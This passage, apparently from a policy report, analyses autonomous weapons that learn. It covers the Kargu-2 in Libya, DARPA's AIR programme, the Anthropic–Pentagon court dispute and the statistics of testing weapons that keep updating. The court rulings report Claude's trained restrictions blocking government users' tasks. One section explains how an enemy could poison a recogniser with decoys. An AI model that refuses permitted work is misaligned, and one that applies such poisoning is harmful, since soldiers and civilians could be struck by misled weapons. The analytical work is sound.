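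The Kargu-2's presence in the Libyan war is well supported. The Panel listed it among the weapons that Turkey had transferred in breach of the embargo. *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) reports that Turkish military sources confirmed to Al-Monitor that forces in Libya had used it several times.

The evidence that it chose its own targets is much weaker. Because of the word "or", the passage doesn't specify which weapon attacked which convoy, and it gives no date, place or victim for an autonomous strike. A Verge article reproduced in the ICRC's online casebook quotes the Panel as saying that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties". In the Panel's text, those words refer to the Pantsir air-defence systems that Haftar's side was using.

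The Panel's sources for this part of its report included confidential military contacts, the UN mission in Libya, think-tank papers and social media. Theatrum Belli's *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye* points out that the investigators worked mostly from a distance. It is hard to see how they could have known that the drones flew without instructions unless someone had monitored their radio links. Even radio silence would not prove this, because an operator might have marked the target before transmissions stopped.

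Turkey denied the claim. Al-Monitor's sources said the drones flew autonomously only to the target area, where operators on the ground decided on each strike. The chief executive of STM, which makes the Kargu-2, told reporters that an operator has to press a button, according to EurAsian Times. Ismail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, also denied autonomous attacks but said in TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* that the capability was technically possible. All of them had an interest in denying the claim, so their statements don't rule out an autonomous attack in Libya, but none has been proven.

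STM's descriptions of the Kargu have varied. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) quotes the phrase "machine learning algorithms embedded on the platform". The Independent's *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time* cites STM as describing the use of machine-learning object classification to select and engage targets. On its current product page, *KARGU*, STM says the operator fully performs the strike. It also advertises a swarm that uses deep learning to detect, classify and track objects in real time.

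The Kargu-2 still appears to use a frozen model, one that does not learn while the drone flies, although STM has not published the details that would confirm this. "Machine learning embedded on the platform" is a natural description of a finished model running on the drone's computer, and "real time" describes how quickly the model classifies what the camera sees.

### Has a fielded weapon learned during a mission?

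None of these accounts from Ukraine, Russia or Libya reports a weapon changing its own weights during a mission. The closest is the CSIS study's statement that machine learning allows a system to "learn from each operation and refine its responses over time", which is part of a general description of what AI can offer. The study adds that the systems at the front were limited to basic recognition and tracking. In its concrete examples, people collect data and retrain the models.

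Some widely available tracking programs keep a small mathematical template of the object they are following and adjust it in every frame as the object turns or the light changes. If a drone's target lock works this way, it does learn in flight, but only what the chosen vehicle looks like now, not which vehicles count as targets. This can still be dangerous, because the template may gradually absorb the background, or a car passing in front, until the drone is following the wrong thing.

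Cheap hardware would not necessarily prevent a weapon from retraining its recogniser. A small model with 3 million weights takes up 12 megabytes at four bytes per weight. A common training method also stores a correction and two running averages for each weight, which brings the total to 48 megabytes, plus working memory for the images. A $100 computer can hold that, though training might be slow. The lack of labels in flight is still a larger obstacle than the hardware.

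The lack of a public example is only moderate evidence that weapons that learn don't exist. There is no public register of weapons software, and a state with such a weapon would have reason to hide that it learns, since an enemy who knew could try to feed it misleading data.

The drones are also hard to inspect. Ukrainian developers encrypt their software so that Russia can't copy it, and a successful attack usually destroys the computer. To prove that a weapon had learned in flight, an investigator would need its weights from before and after, or at least a log of the changes. Video of a drone behaving differently at the end of a flight would not be enough, because the operator might have changed a setting, or a model with fixed weights might have responded to earlier inputs stored in its memory.

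### Could others train weapons without a combat archive?

Ukraine can currently trade access to its combat footage. Reuters describes the country as keen to use its experience to keep its allies' interest and funding, and Lawfare counts the combat data among its assets. If developers could replace this footage with data that software generates itself, it would lose some of its value, and a state that had not fought a recent war, or an armed group with a few programmers, could train a competent weapon.

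The Ukrainian company ZIR trained the recognition model in its targeting kit on openly available data. According to CSIS, the kit detects and locks on to targets from 1 kilometre away, and distinguishes among infantry, tanks, trucks and civilian cars. Developers also use free autopilot and image-recognition software. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* finds that AI in Russia has done best in companies that also serve civilian markets. These companies retrain their models on civilian and security data.

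These developers worked without a government's combat archive, but they still relied on pictures that other people had taken and put online. Public images of tanks are plentiful partly because soldiers and journalists have been posting them from Ukraine since 2022. An armed group elsewhere could use the same images, especially against an army with the same Soviet-designed vehicles, but it would still be relying on footage from a real war.

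Governments' behaviour suggests that real footage is still worth having. Britain has many AI researchers and could simulate many tanks, yet it sought access to Ukraine's images. Russia built its own service. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the British agreement also served diplomatic purposes and companies may take free data whether or not they need it. A stronger test would train one recogniser on simulated images, another on public images and a third on combat footage, then compare their correct identifications and false alarms on footage from a later month.

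The need for an archive probably differs between parts of a weapon. Simulation already works well for steering, as the racing drones and the fixed-wing interceptor showed, and a group without an archive could use the same methods. Recognition is harder to simulate, because the simulator's designers have to know what a damaged, muddy vehicle under a net looks like through a cheap thermal camera.

Developers also need combat footage to find out whether a recogniser works. A group without any could train a model that performs well in its own simulator, but would have little idea how often it would mistake a tractor for an armoured vehicle. A cautious army might not field such a weapon, but a group that cared less about civilians might, so cheaper training could spread unreliable weapons sooner than reliable ones.

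### Faster answers to countermeasures

The second possible effect of self-generated experience is faster adaptation to countermeasures. Jamming made terminal guidance valuable, and because that guidance depends on a camera, each side now has more reason to use decoys, nets and camouflage, which then require new training data. Developers who had seen one new kind of netting could simulate it on every vehicle, in every season, without waiting for a week of footage, and could also train against nets that nobody had built yet.

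As an invented example, suppose the enemy changes its camouflage and the recogniser fails from that day until an update arrives. The update takes 14 days, with 7 to collect footage, 2 to label it, 1 to train the model, and 4 to test and deliver it. If simulation replaces collection and labelling with one day of work, the update takes 6 days.

| Situation | Enemy changes camouflage every | Update takes | Share of time the recogniser works |
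|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides rely on real experience | 20 days | 14 days | 30% |
| Only the drone's developers use simulation | 20 days | 6 days | 70% |
| The enemy also uses simulation to design camouflage | 8 days | 6 days | 25% |

The developers gain a large advantage, then lose it when the enemy adopts the same method. In the last row, both sides work much faster and the recogniser is slightly less useful than at the start.

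The Ukrainian record gives reasons to doubt that the gain would be this large. Someone at the front still has to notice the new netting and send back at least one good picture. Soldiers also have to make the nets and fit them to thousands of vehicles, which no simulator can speed up. The Avengers team's experience with the road cameras suggests that the most damaging changes may be those developers didn't think to simulate. The team could have varied the colour and angle of every truck on the road without preparing the model for trucks that were no longer on the road.

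If simulation did remove most of the time spent collecting and labelling data, testing and delivery would take 4 of the remaining 6 days. An army that wanted to go even faster would have to save time on testing or delivery, and skipping tests is easier than speeding up the delivery of software to drones in trenches.

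## Publications, contracts and company rules: where the methods are developed

Civilian researchers developed most of the learning methods described so far. DeepMind published AlphaZero's self-play procedure, for example, and people at a university, a research institute and a start-up built the Darwin Gödel Machine. Armed forces mainly pay defence companies to adapt such methods to aircraft and weapons, though they also fund some basic research, as the US Army and Air Force did with SEAL.

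Papers and contracts are good evidence of who is working on what, but much weaker evidence of how well the results perform, because customers sign contracts before the work is done.

### Who does the work

Some commercial laboratories now openly pursue recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs a better AI, which in turn designs a better one. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, names a start-up devoted to this aim, Recursive, lists several others, and reports that the largest AI companies are considering it too. None of this is weapons research, but a general method for improving software could also improve a target recogniser if someone could score the results.

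Universities publish much of the work on flight, including the racing drones from Zurich and Delft. Among defence companies, Helsing trained its Centaur agent by self-play. In 2021, Shield AI acquired the technique by buying Heron Systems, whose agent Falco had won AlphaDogfight. Anduril builds uncrewed fighters and interceptor drones, but contracts for finished products contain little information about how a company trains its software.

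In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024), Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues use Shield AI as an example to argue that export controls on chips can't stop autonomous weapons from spreading. The computer that lets the company's V-BAT drone fly autonomously performs up to 100 trillion operations a second, while the US controls they describe started at 4,800 trillion. However, this computer only runs the finished model, and training can take far more computing power. AlphaZero's training used 5,000 chips, so the controls might still slow a developer who needed billions of simulated engagements to train a model.

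In China, civilian and military research are especially hard to separate. Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite an estimate that 48 universities and 45 companies were developing uncrewed or autonomous underwater vehicles by 2021. Tianjin's city government promotes dozens of models for civilian and military use. Qiming Yang's group, which trained an agent to choose air-combat manoeuvres, worked at Northwestern Polytechnical University, a major centre of defence research. The United States has blacklisted several leading Chinese universities for contributing to AI weapons.

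These numbers show a broad effort, but a university with one graduate student working on the subject counts as much as one with a large laboratory, and some of the underwater vehicles counted may not learn at all. Counting papers would have similar problems. The paper on the racing drone Swift would count as civilian and Lockheed Martin's paper on AlphaDogfight as military, although both describe agents that learned to fly by reinforcement learning in a simulator.

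### DARPA's learning programmes

In 2017 DARPA began Lifelong Learning Machines, a research programme on systems that keep learning while in use without losing their earlier skills. The programme is clear evidence that the US military was interested in such systems, but it funded basic research rather than a weapon. Preventing the loss of earlier skills, known as catastrophic forgetting, was also hard, and SEAL still suffered from it in 2025.

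Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR) is much closer to a weapon. DARPA asked for proposals in November 2022, and DefenseScoop's *DARPA calling for AI reinforcements to bolster US air combat capability* (2022) quotes the programme's goal as "dominant tactical autonomy". AIR follows ACE, the programme that put agents into the X-62A, and moves from dogfights to combat between groups of aircraft beyond visual range. DARPA's *AIR* lists problems that earlier research avoided, including real sensors, larger engagements, changing conditions and deception. The agents fly first on crewed F-16s and later on an uncrewed combat aircraft. In Shephard's *AI-controlled F-16s advance towards autonomous multi-aircraft operations in US*, AIR's manager, Patrick Highland, describes a "planned evolution" from single aircraft to several flying together.

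Trimble, in *DARPA Moves Autonomous Air Combat To Beyond Visual Range*, put the programme at $70 million, and Inside Defense reported that DARPA planned several contracts over four years. Lockheed Martin (2024) announced one worth $4.6 million. BAE Systems reported another, worth $4 million, in *Artificial Intelligence Reinforcement (AIR) program to advance autonomous air combat* (2024). In August 2025 DARPA ordered a further $11.4 million of work from Systems & Technology Research (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *STR moves forward on DARPA AIR job to develop artificial intelligence*). The three awards total $20 million, less than a third of the announced budget.

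DARPA wants AIR to produce models that "automatically improve with more data". This probably refers to the models of aircraft, sensors and opponents that make up the simulator, not to a weapon that learns in flight. Each flight would supply data to correct the simulator, and engineers would then train better agents in it, much as Swift's makers did with their racing drone. If they freeze and test each new agent before it flies, AIR belongs in the third of the five cases, learning between missions. The programme's other technical aim, "real-time" tactical execution, requires the agents to decide quickly but not to learn while flying.

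### From a university paper to an air-combat contract

The path from civilian research to AIR is easiest to follow at Lockheed Martin. In 2018 Tuomas Haarnoja and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, published soft actor-critic, a reinforcement-learning algorithm they had tested on simulated robots, including a humanoid that had to learn to walk.

Soft actor-critic rewards an agent for keeping its behaviour varied as well as for succeeding. At each step, the agent tries to maximise the expected total of

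r + αH,

where r is the ordinary reward, H is the entropy of its choice (a measure of how unpredictable the choice is), and α sets how much variety is worth. Suppose that turning left earns 1, turning right earns 0.95 and α is 0.1. An agent that always turns left gets 1. An agent that picks each direction half the time gets 0.975 on average plus a bonus of about 0.07, so it keeps trying both. If turning right earned only 0.5, the best policy would choose it less than 1% of the time. The bonus stops the agent from settling on one manoeuvre before it has explored the others. The algorithm can also reuse old experience, which reduces the amount of new simulation it needs.

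Pope, Ide and colleagues at Lockheed Martin used this algorithm to train the agent that came second in AlphaDogfight in 2020. Four years later, DARPA gave the company its AIR contract to develop simulations and agents for long-range combat. The engineers named the algorithm they used in the contest, but Lockheed Martin's announcement of the AIR contract does not specify one. The company's experience, rather than any known code, connects the two projects.

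This did not require the Berkeley researchers to work on weapons. A government that wanted to prevent it by restricting publication would have had to restrict a paper about walking robots. Simmons-Edler and colleagues think it is more practical to protect military datasets and trained weapon models, which are harder to reproduce than an algorithm. Ukraine, for example, refuses to let foreign companies copy its combat footage.

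### What secrecy hides

Contract announcements usually include the company, the price and the aim, but seldom the training data, the test results or the number of times the software has changed. Even the most important result of a publicised programme can remain secret. The US Air Force, for example, withheld the X-62A's record against a human pilot.

Secrecy also distorts comparisons between countries. DARPA publicly invites proposals, so a count of public programmes will include many American ones, but it may miss work that a state assigns to its own institutes without a public contract. Classified work could include a weapon that learns while in use.

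### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Some civilian companies try to limit what armed forces do with their models, and in 2026 the US government tried to make one of them, Anthropic, drop its limits. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), US intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude language models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. That maximum is nearly three times AIR's announced budget. Anthropic's terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

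In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the court papers call the Department of War, demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. The company also said that dropping the two restrictions would contradict its values. Amodei offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

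On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without restrictions. If it refused, the Pentagon would either exclude it as a supplier or invoke a law that could compel it to comply. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and the Pentagon designated it a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the government exclude a supplier whose products someone might sabotage or manipulate. According to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), no American company had received this label before.

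The government gave several reasons. Hegseth would not let any supplier hold a veto over the military. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic could alter or disable the model during an operation, that Claude might "drift" as the company introduced new data, and that the Pentagon would be relying on a "black box" controlled by a hostile party. Michael also said Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to call them in real time for an exception to the limits, and that one executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues more generally that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful uses of essential software. This is a real problem for commanders, who need to know before an operation whether the software will perform its task.

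The evidence in the California case undermined the fears about drift and remote control. A Claude model does not learn or change once deployed, and Anthropic can't alter it, switch it off or read the Pentagon's prompts. To change the model, the company must train a new version, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. On 27 August the judge ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism.

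A federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one, in a parallel case under a different law. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority pointed out that Anthropic trains restrictions into its models, and that these had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks. This, along with a dispute over whether the contract barred using Claude in a military operation overseas, left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. The majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulation.

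The two courts seem to have interpreted some of the same events differently. The California judge noted that the health officials whose requests were refused had been using the ordinary commercial model, and that Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the overseas operation. The law in the California case also concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers "any person", which makes it easier to apply to an American company.

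On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably rehear it.

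The dispute suggests that a developer has some power over its own product but little over the military's wider choices. Anthropic could decline to sell Claude on the Pentagon's terms, but while the Pentagon was a customer, the company could not technically enforce the two limits or see whether anyone broke them. Hegseth also told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised the same concerns. A refusal would have much more effect if those suppliers raised them too, or if no rival had a model nearly as good.

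### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon as Anthropic's talks collapsed. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* reproduces part of the contract, which permits use for "all lawful purposes". The Pentagon may not use the system to direct autonomous weapons independently "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* points out that neither company has released its whole contract. The main difference is that Anthropic wanted a ban that applied even where the government considered the use lawful, while OpenAI's ban depends on the government's own rules.

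The Pentagon writes some of those rules. If it dropped a requirement for human control from its policy, OpenAI's ban might shrink too. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, examine whether the contract's wording could keep the ban intact after such a change. The contract cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons by its date, 25 January 2023, which might help OpenAI argue that this version still applies. But the date appears in the sentence that requires testing, not in the one about human control.

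OpenAI also says it will not put its models on "edge devices", such as a drone's onboard computer, and that it can run classifiers (programs that look for forbidden uses) to check that the Pentagon respects the limits. Keeping the models off edge devices should make them harder to build into a weapon, but a model in a data centre could still send targets to a drone by radio. The classifiers would then have to identify what the messages were for.

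A language model could also help make a weapon and then have no further contact with it. For example, a defence company could ask the model to write the reward formula for training an attack drone, as a language model did for robots in *Eureka*. A rule against directing autonomous weapons does not obviously cover designing them.

### The argument that competition weakens testing

Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect autonomous weapons to make wars more frequent, because leaders who risk fewer of their own soldiers face less opposition at home. They also fear an arms race. When they wrote in 2024, China and Russia aimed to begin large-scale automation of their forces in 2028–2030, and the Pentagon's Replicator programme aimed to deploy thousands of uncrewed systems within two years. They add that secrecy leaves fewer people able to assess new weapons, so leaders may overestimate what the weapons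 can do.

Their argument is mainly about war and research, but it easily extends to learning systems that have had too little testing. Testing takes time, and a state that believes its rival is about to field a better weapon has a reason to cut testing short. Learning in use would be especially tempting, because the weapon could adapt to the enemy without waiting for a new version.

Conitzer's game analysis helps to show when this kind of pressure leads to a bad result. Two players each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting is worth 1 to the player who does it and causes expected damage r to both. In one version, the risks add together, so each player gets 1 − 2r if both start. In a second version, two processes are no more dangerous than one. The numbers below are the payoffs to one player.

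| Damage r | Both start | Only this player starts | Only the other starts | Neither starts | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¼, risks add up | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0 | Start |
| ¾, risks add up | −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0 | Start |
| 1½, risks add up | −2 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 | Don't start |
| 1½, risks don't add up | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 | Do what the other does |

When the risks add together, starting changes a player's own payoff by 1 − r, whatever the other player does. Each player therefore gains by starting if r is below 1. But if r is between ½ and 1, both end up worse off than if neither had started, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. If r is above 1, starting harms even the player who starts.

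Conitzer compares the second version to two neighbours sharing a house that may be extremely flammable. If one is going to light candles anyway, the other gains nothing by sitting in the dark. Yet both would prefer that neither lit any, and neither would want to break an arrangement to light none. In this situation, the players mainly need a way to assure each other that they will hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, assurance isn't enough, because each still gains by cheating.

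The game was not designed for weapons, but "starting" could stand for fielding a learning weapon before engineers have tested it properly. The version in which risks add up seems to fit better, since two armies with unreliable weapons would cause more accidents than one. But the damage is not shared equally, and much of it may fall on civilians, who are not players. Their losses appear in the table only if a commander counts them.

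### What a commander loses by fielding an unreliable weapon

The best reply to the competition argument is that an untested weapon is also bad for the army that uses it. It may miss its targets, attack friendly troops or strike a cheap decoy. If these losses outweigh the advantage of being first, the third row of the table applies, and the army should wait even if its rival does not.

Some evidence supports this. Simmons-Edler and colleagues themselves expect that commanders' inability to check an AI's advice will slow the spread of AI command systems in the short term, though they worry that commanders will stop caring about this as the systems improve. Michael's complaints about drift and black boxes also suggest that Pentagon officials value predictability. But the same officials were also demanding the freedom to use Claude for a task its maker considered it too unreliable to do.

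The strength of the reply depends on how well the existing weapon works. In a hypothetical example, an army has 100 drones that would destroy 60 enemy vehicles with their tested software. An untested update has a 70% chance of working, which would raise the number to 80, and a 30% chance of a fault that would cut it to 10. With the update, the drones would destroy 59 vehicles on average, so the commander does slightly better to wait. But if the enemy changes its camouflage, the drones might destroy only 20 with the tested software. If the update was trained on the new camouflage and still averages 59, a commander who is losing ground has a strong reason to use it that night.

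There is no public case of an army fielding an untested learning weapon because a rival was ahead, so the competition argument remains a prediction. The counterargument is also uncertain because it assumes that commanders find out when their weapons fail, and an army may mistakenly record a burning tractor as a destroyed tank.

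## Statistical analysis of testing a weapon that keeps learning

In the last example, the commander knew that the update had a 70% chance of working. In practice, engineers have to estimate this probability from tests, and they need more tests when an army will accept less risk. The calculation is short for a frozen model. A model that keeps changing needs many more tests, because a test of one version is not automatically evidence about the next.

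### What a clean record shows

Suppose engineers want to show that a frozen target recogniser mistakes a harmless object for an armoured vehicle less than once in 1,000 encounters. In each trial, they show it one harmless object and count a failure if it reports an armoured vehicle.

Let p be the unknown failure rate. The recogniser passes a single trial with probability 1 − p, so it passes n independent trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, the engineers rule out any failure rate that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they cannot rule out therefore satisfies

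(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Under the statistical rule of three, if a weapon completes n independent trials without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A hundred trials without a failure therefore show only that the rate is probably below 3%. Lowering that bound to 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

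The 95% confidence describes the test procedure, in which a recogniser with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse would pass all 3,000 trials at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that this particular recogniser has a 95% chance of being good enough.

Even a recogniser with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, ten times better than required, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 trials. After one failure, the upper bound rises to about 1.6 in 1,000, and the engineers would need roughly 4,700 trials in total, with no second failure, to bring it back down to 1 in 1,000. If they retrain the recogniser to fix the mistake, they have a new model and must start counting again.

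A false-report rate of 1 in 1,000 is also not a very strict standard. If 100 drones each pass 50 harmless objects in a night, there are 5,000 encounters, and a recogniser at the permitted rate would make about five false reports.

### What the trials have to resemble

The rule assumes independent trials. Engineers could cut 3,000 frames from 30 videos, but 100 frames of the same tractor in the same light are nearly the same test repeated. If the recogniser gets each video either entirely right or entirely wrong, there are only 30 trials, and the bound is about 10%.

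The trials also have to resemble the conditions in which the weapon will be used. If 500 of the 3,000 objects were tractors and the recogniser made no mistakes, its failure rate on tractors alone could still be as high as 3/500, or 6 in 1,000, which is too high for a farming district.

The calculation assumes that encounters are random draws, but an enemy deliberately looks for the rare input that causes a failure and then repeats it, as the attackers did with KataGo's blind spots. A weakness that appears in one natural scene out of 100,000 would probably not show up in 3,000 trials, but an enemy who found it could trigger it every time.

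Realistic trials are also expensive and slow. A computer can run a recogniser on 3,000 stored images in minutes, but flying a drone past 3,000 real vehicles, with real jamming and bad weather, could take months. Engineers will therefore run most of their trials on images or in simulation, where they can run many more but the conditions are less like war.

### When every update starts the count again

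If the developers retrain the recogniser every week and each update invalidates the earlier test results, a year of updates needs 52 × 3,000 = 156,000 error-free trials. If the trials use stored images, the main expense would be collecting and labelling enough new ones. With live flights, the test team would have to fly about 430 a day to finish testing each version before the next replaced it.

Even this gives 95% confidence only in each version separately. If all 52 versions had a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, two or three would probably pass. To be 95% confident that no inadequate version passes during the year, the engineers would have to limit each one's chance of passing to 0.05/52. That takes about 6,900 failure-free trials per version, or 361,000 in total.

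A weapon that learns during a mission has no finished version to test. Engineers could instead test the whole process, with each trial a complete mission that starts from the same weights and includes whatever the weapon learns during it. The rule of three then gives a bound on failures per mission. The bound applies to real missions only if the weapon learns the same kinds of things in them as in the test missions, and if it returns to its original weights after each mission, since the trials don't cover a weapon that starts with what it learned on an earlier one.

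### Ways to need fewer trials

Some test results should remain valid after an update. Suppose that a tenth of the objects a drone meets are under camouflage netting, and the developers restrict updates to a separate model that handles only those objects, leaving the original recogniser unchanged. The engineers run 2,700 trials on objects without netting just once, and 300 trials on netted objects every week. Each new version then has 3,000 clean trials behind it, in the right proportions, and the year's total falls to 18,300.

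This assumes that fixed, well-tested code assigns each object to a model. If the developers retrained the whole recogniser on pictures of nets, its answers could change for any object. The calculation also assumes that the share of objects under nets stays the same. If half of all objects were under nets, the 300 weekly trials would allow a failure rate of up to 1% on that half, which alone could make the overall rate 1 in 200.

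Another method discounts old evidence instead of discarding it. If each old trial counts as nine-tenths of a trial after a weekly update, 3,000 trials count as 2,700 the following week, and 300 new ones restore the total. This again requires 18,300 trials a year. But the nine-tenths figure is a guess about how much updates usually change the weapon, and a single drastic update makes it wrong.

The third method, which seems the most promising for recognisers, compares each new version with the first. The engineers begin with 6,000 clean trials of the original, which bounds its failure rate at 1 in 2,000. Each week, they run the original and the new version on 6,000 fresh, unlabelled scenes of ordinary traffic, and people check only the scenes on which the two disagree. The original bound already covers any false report that both versions make. If people find no new false reports among the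 disagreements, such reports add at most another 1 in 2,000 to the failure rate. With disagreement on 1% of scenes, people would label 60 a week, or about 9,100 in the year including the first 6,000. The two bounds hold together with at least 90% confidence, slightly less than before.

| Approach | Labelled trials in a year | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| One frozen model | 3,000 | Conditions stay like those in the tests |
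| Weekly updates, all earlier evidence void | 156,000 | Nothing about what an update changes |
| Monthly updates, all earlier evidence void | 36,000 | The army can wait up to a month for a change |
| Weekly updates to netted objects only | 18,300 | The change stays confined, and so does the share of nets |
| Weekly updates, old trials discounted by a tenth | 18,300 | No update makes a sudden large change |
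| Weekly comparison with the original | About 9,100 | Few disagreements, which people judge correctly |

All of these still need scenes that resemble the next battle, and none of them makes an adaptive enemy behave like a random sample.

### How a learning weapon gets worse

Catastrophic forgetting is the most direct reason not to trust old evidence. It happens because old and new skills depend on the same weights. In the toy recogniser, with weights of 0.3 for the engine and 0.7 for the outline and a threshold of 0.6, a tank under a net might measure 0.9 on the engine and 0.45 on the outline. Its total is 0.585, so the recogniser misses it. Training on pictures of netted tanks could move both weights to 0.5, which raises the total to 0.675, enough to detect the tank. The same change raises the tractor from 0.55 to 0.65, so the recogniser now mistakes it for a tank. The new pictures included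 no tractors, so the training did not correct this error.

Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old pictures into the new training, a method called rehearsal. If the old pictures include tractors, training might produce weights of 0.3 and 0.8 instead. The netted tank then scores 0.63 and the tractor 0.59, so both are classified correctly, but only narrowly. Rehearsal cannot protect a skill if nobody kept the pictures used to train it, and a small munition may not have room to store many.

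A weapon that learns from its own labels can also reinforce its own errors. In the earlier test, the recogniser correctly reported 80 armoured vehicles and wrongly reported 9 other objects as armoured vehicles. If those reports became training labels, about 10% of the "armoured vehicles" in the training data would be something else. If training on them loosened the recogniser as much as lowering the threshold did, the next batch would contain 95 correct reports and 90 wrong ones, so almost half of the labels would be false. The recogniser would still get a perfect score against its own labels in both rounds. The 20 vehicles it missed the first time would never enter the data as vehicles.

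An enemy can cause such errors deliberately. It could drape patterned tarpaulins over cheap wooden decoys and let drones destroy them until the other side's developers label everything with that pattern as a decoy. After the next update, it could move the tarpaulins to real tanks. Ordinary tests would not reveal the problem unless they included a real tank under that pattern. If the weapon is updated only between missions, people can ask why so many decoys look alike, but a weapon that retrains itself in flight learns from scenes the enemy has arranged before anyone can check them. If Russia does learn from civilians' videos of its strikes, as Luzghin argues, Ukraine could stage misleading ones.

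An adversary may want to cause an incident as well as waste a munition. US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote in a letter about the Pentagon's plans for autonomous weapons that an incident could lead to restrictions on American bases or overflights. Adversaries therefore have a reason to cause one by manipulating weapons that the Pentagon has fielded in a hurry.

Weapons that learn separately will also come to behave differently. If 100 drones leave the factory with identical weights and each learns from its own week of flying, there are 100 models to test. At 3,000 trials each, that is 300,000 trials a week. A pilot who has learned what one drone mistakes for a tank can't assume that the next drone makes the same mistake. One benefit is that a trick that fools one drone may not fool them all. Developers could get much of that benefit with less testing by training four or five different models,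 freezing them and testing each.

### Which remedies help

Freezing the recogniser before deployment prevents it from getting worse in the field in any of these ways, but does not fix mistakes already in the weights or the effects of corrupted data that entered before the freeze.

Updating only between missions keeps most of the benefit of learning, provided the army uses the pause to inspect the data and test the updated weapon.

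Automated regression tests, which rerun old tests on each new version, are the obvious way to use a short pause. They detect forgetting well, since a stored set of tractor pictures would reveal the change in the toy recogniser. They are less likely to reveal a vulnerability to a trick nobody has photographed. They are also less informative when developers use them to choose among many candidates. A recogniser with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure, but if developers try 20 such candidates on fresh trials and keep any that pass, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass.

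Of the remedies, fixed limits outside the learned part depend least on statistics. Ordinary code can enforce a boundary, end a drone's mission after an hour, or stop the drone after one attack, as long as the learning software cannot rewrite that code. These limits cap the number of mistakes but do not make any single mistake less likely.

An army can easily return to an earlier version if it keeps a copy, but it first has to notice that the new one is worse. Suppose an update doubles the rate of false reports from 1 to 2 per 1,000 encounters. Over 3,000 encounters, the army should expect six false reports instead of three. If it goes back to the old version whenever it counts six or more, it will miss the doubling 45% of the time. It will also abandon 8% of updates that leave the rate unchanged. These figures assume that the army correctly counts every false report, which is unlikely in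 a war.

Whether a weapon's software should keep learning probably depends on what that software does. A controller that adjusts in flight to a worn motor or a strong wind can get quick, reliable feedback from its own motion sensors, and fixed limits can contain its errors. A target recogniser has no comparable feedback and its errors can kill people, so the case for freezing it is much stronger.

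### A frozen weapon can go out of date

The best argument against freezing a weapon's weights is that the enemy keeps adapting. A clean test record describes performance under the conditions at the time of the trials. The Avengers team's road-camera models lost much of their value when Russian forces stopped using the roads, though the models' weights were not the cause.

Suppose a frozen recogniser starts with a failure rate of 0.5 in 1,000, and the rate doubles every month as the battlefield changes. After five months it is 16 in 1,000. An update tested in only 300 trials, all under current conditions and without a failure, has an upper bound on its failure rate of 10 in 1,000. The lightly tested update is then the safer choice, and a rule requiring 3,000 trials before any change would keep the worse weapon in use.

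How often this happens depends on which kind of error becomes more common. New camouflage mostly makes a recogniser miss tanks, which wastes a munition but does not endanger civilians. False reports of targets become more common when civilian life changes, for example if ambulance crews start fitting anti-drone nets like those on military trucks. Besides using the old version or the new one, an army can have a person approve each target until the testing is done.

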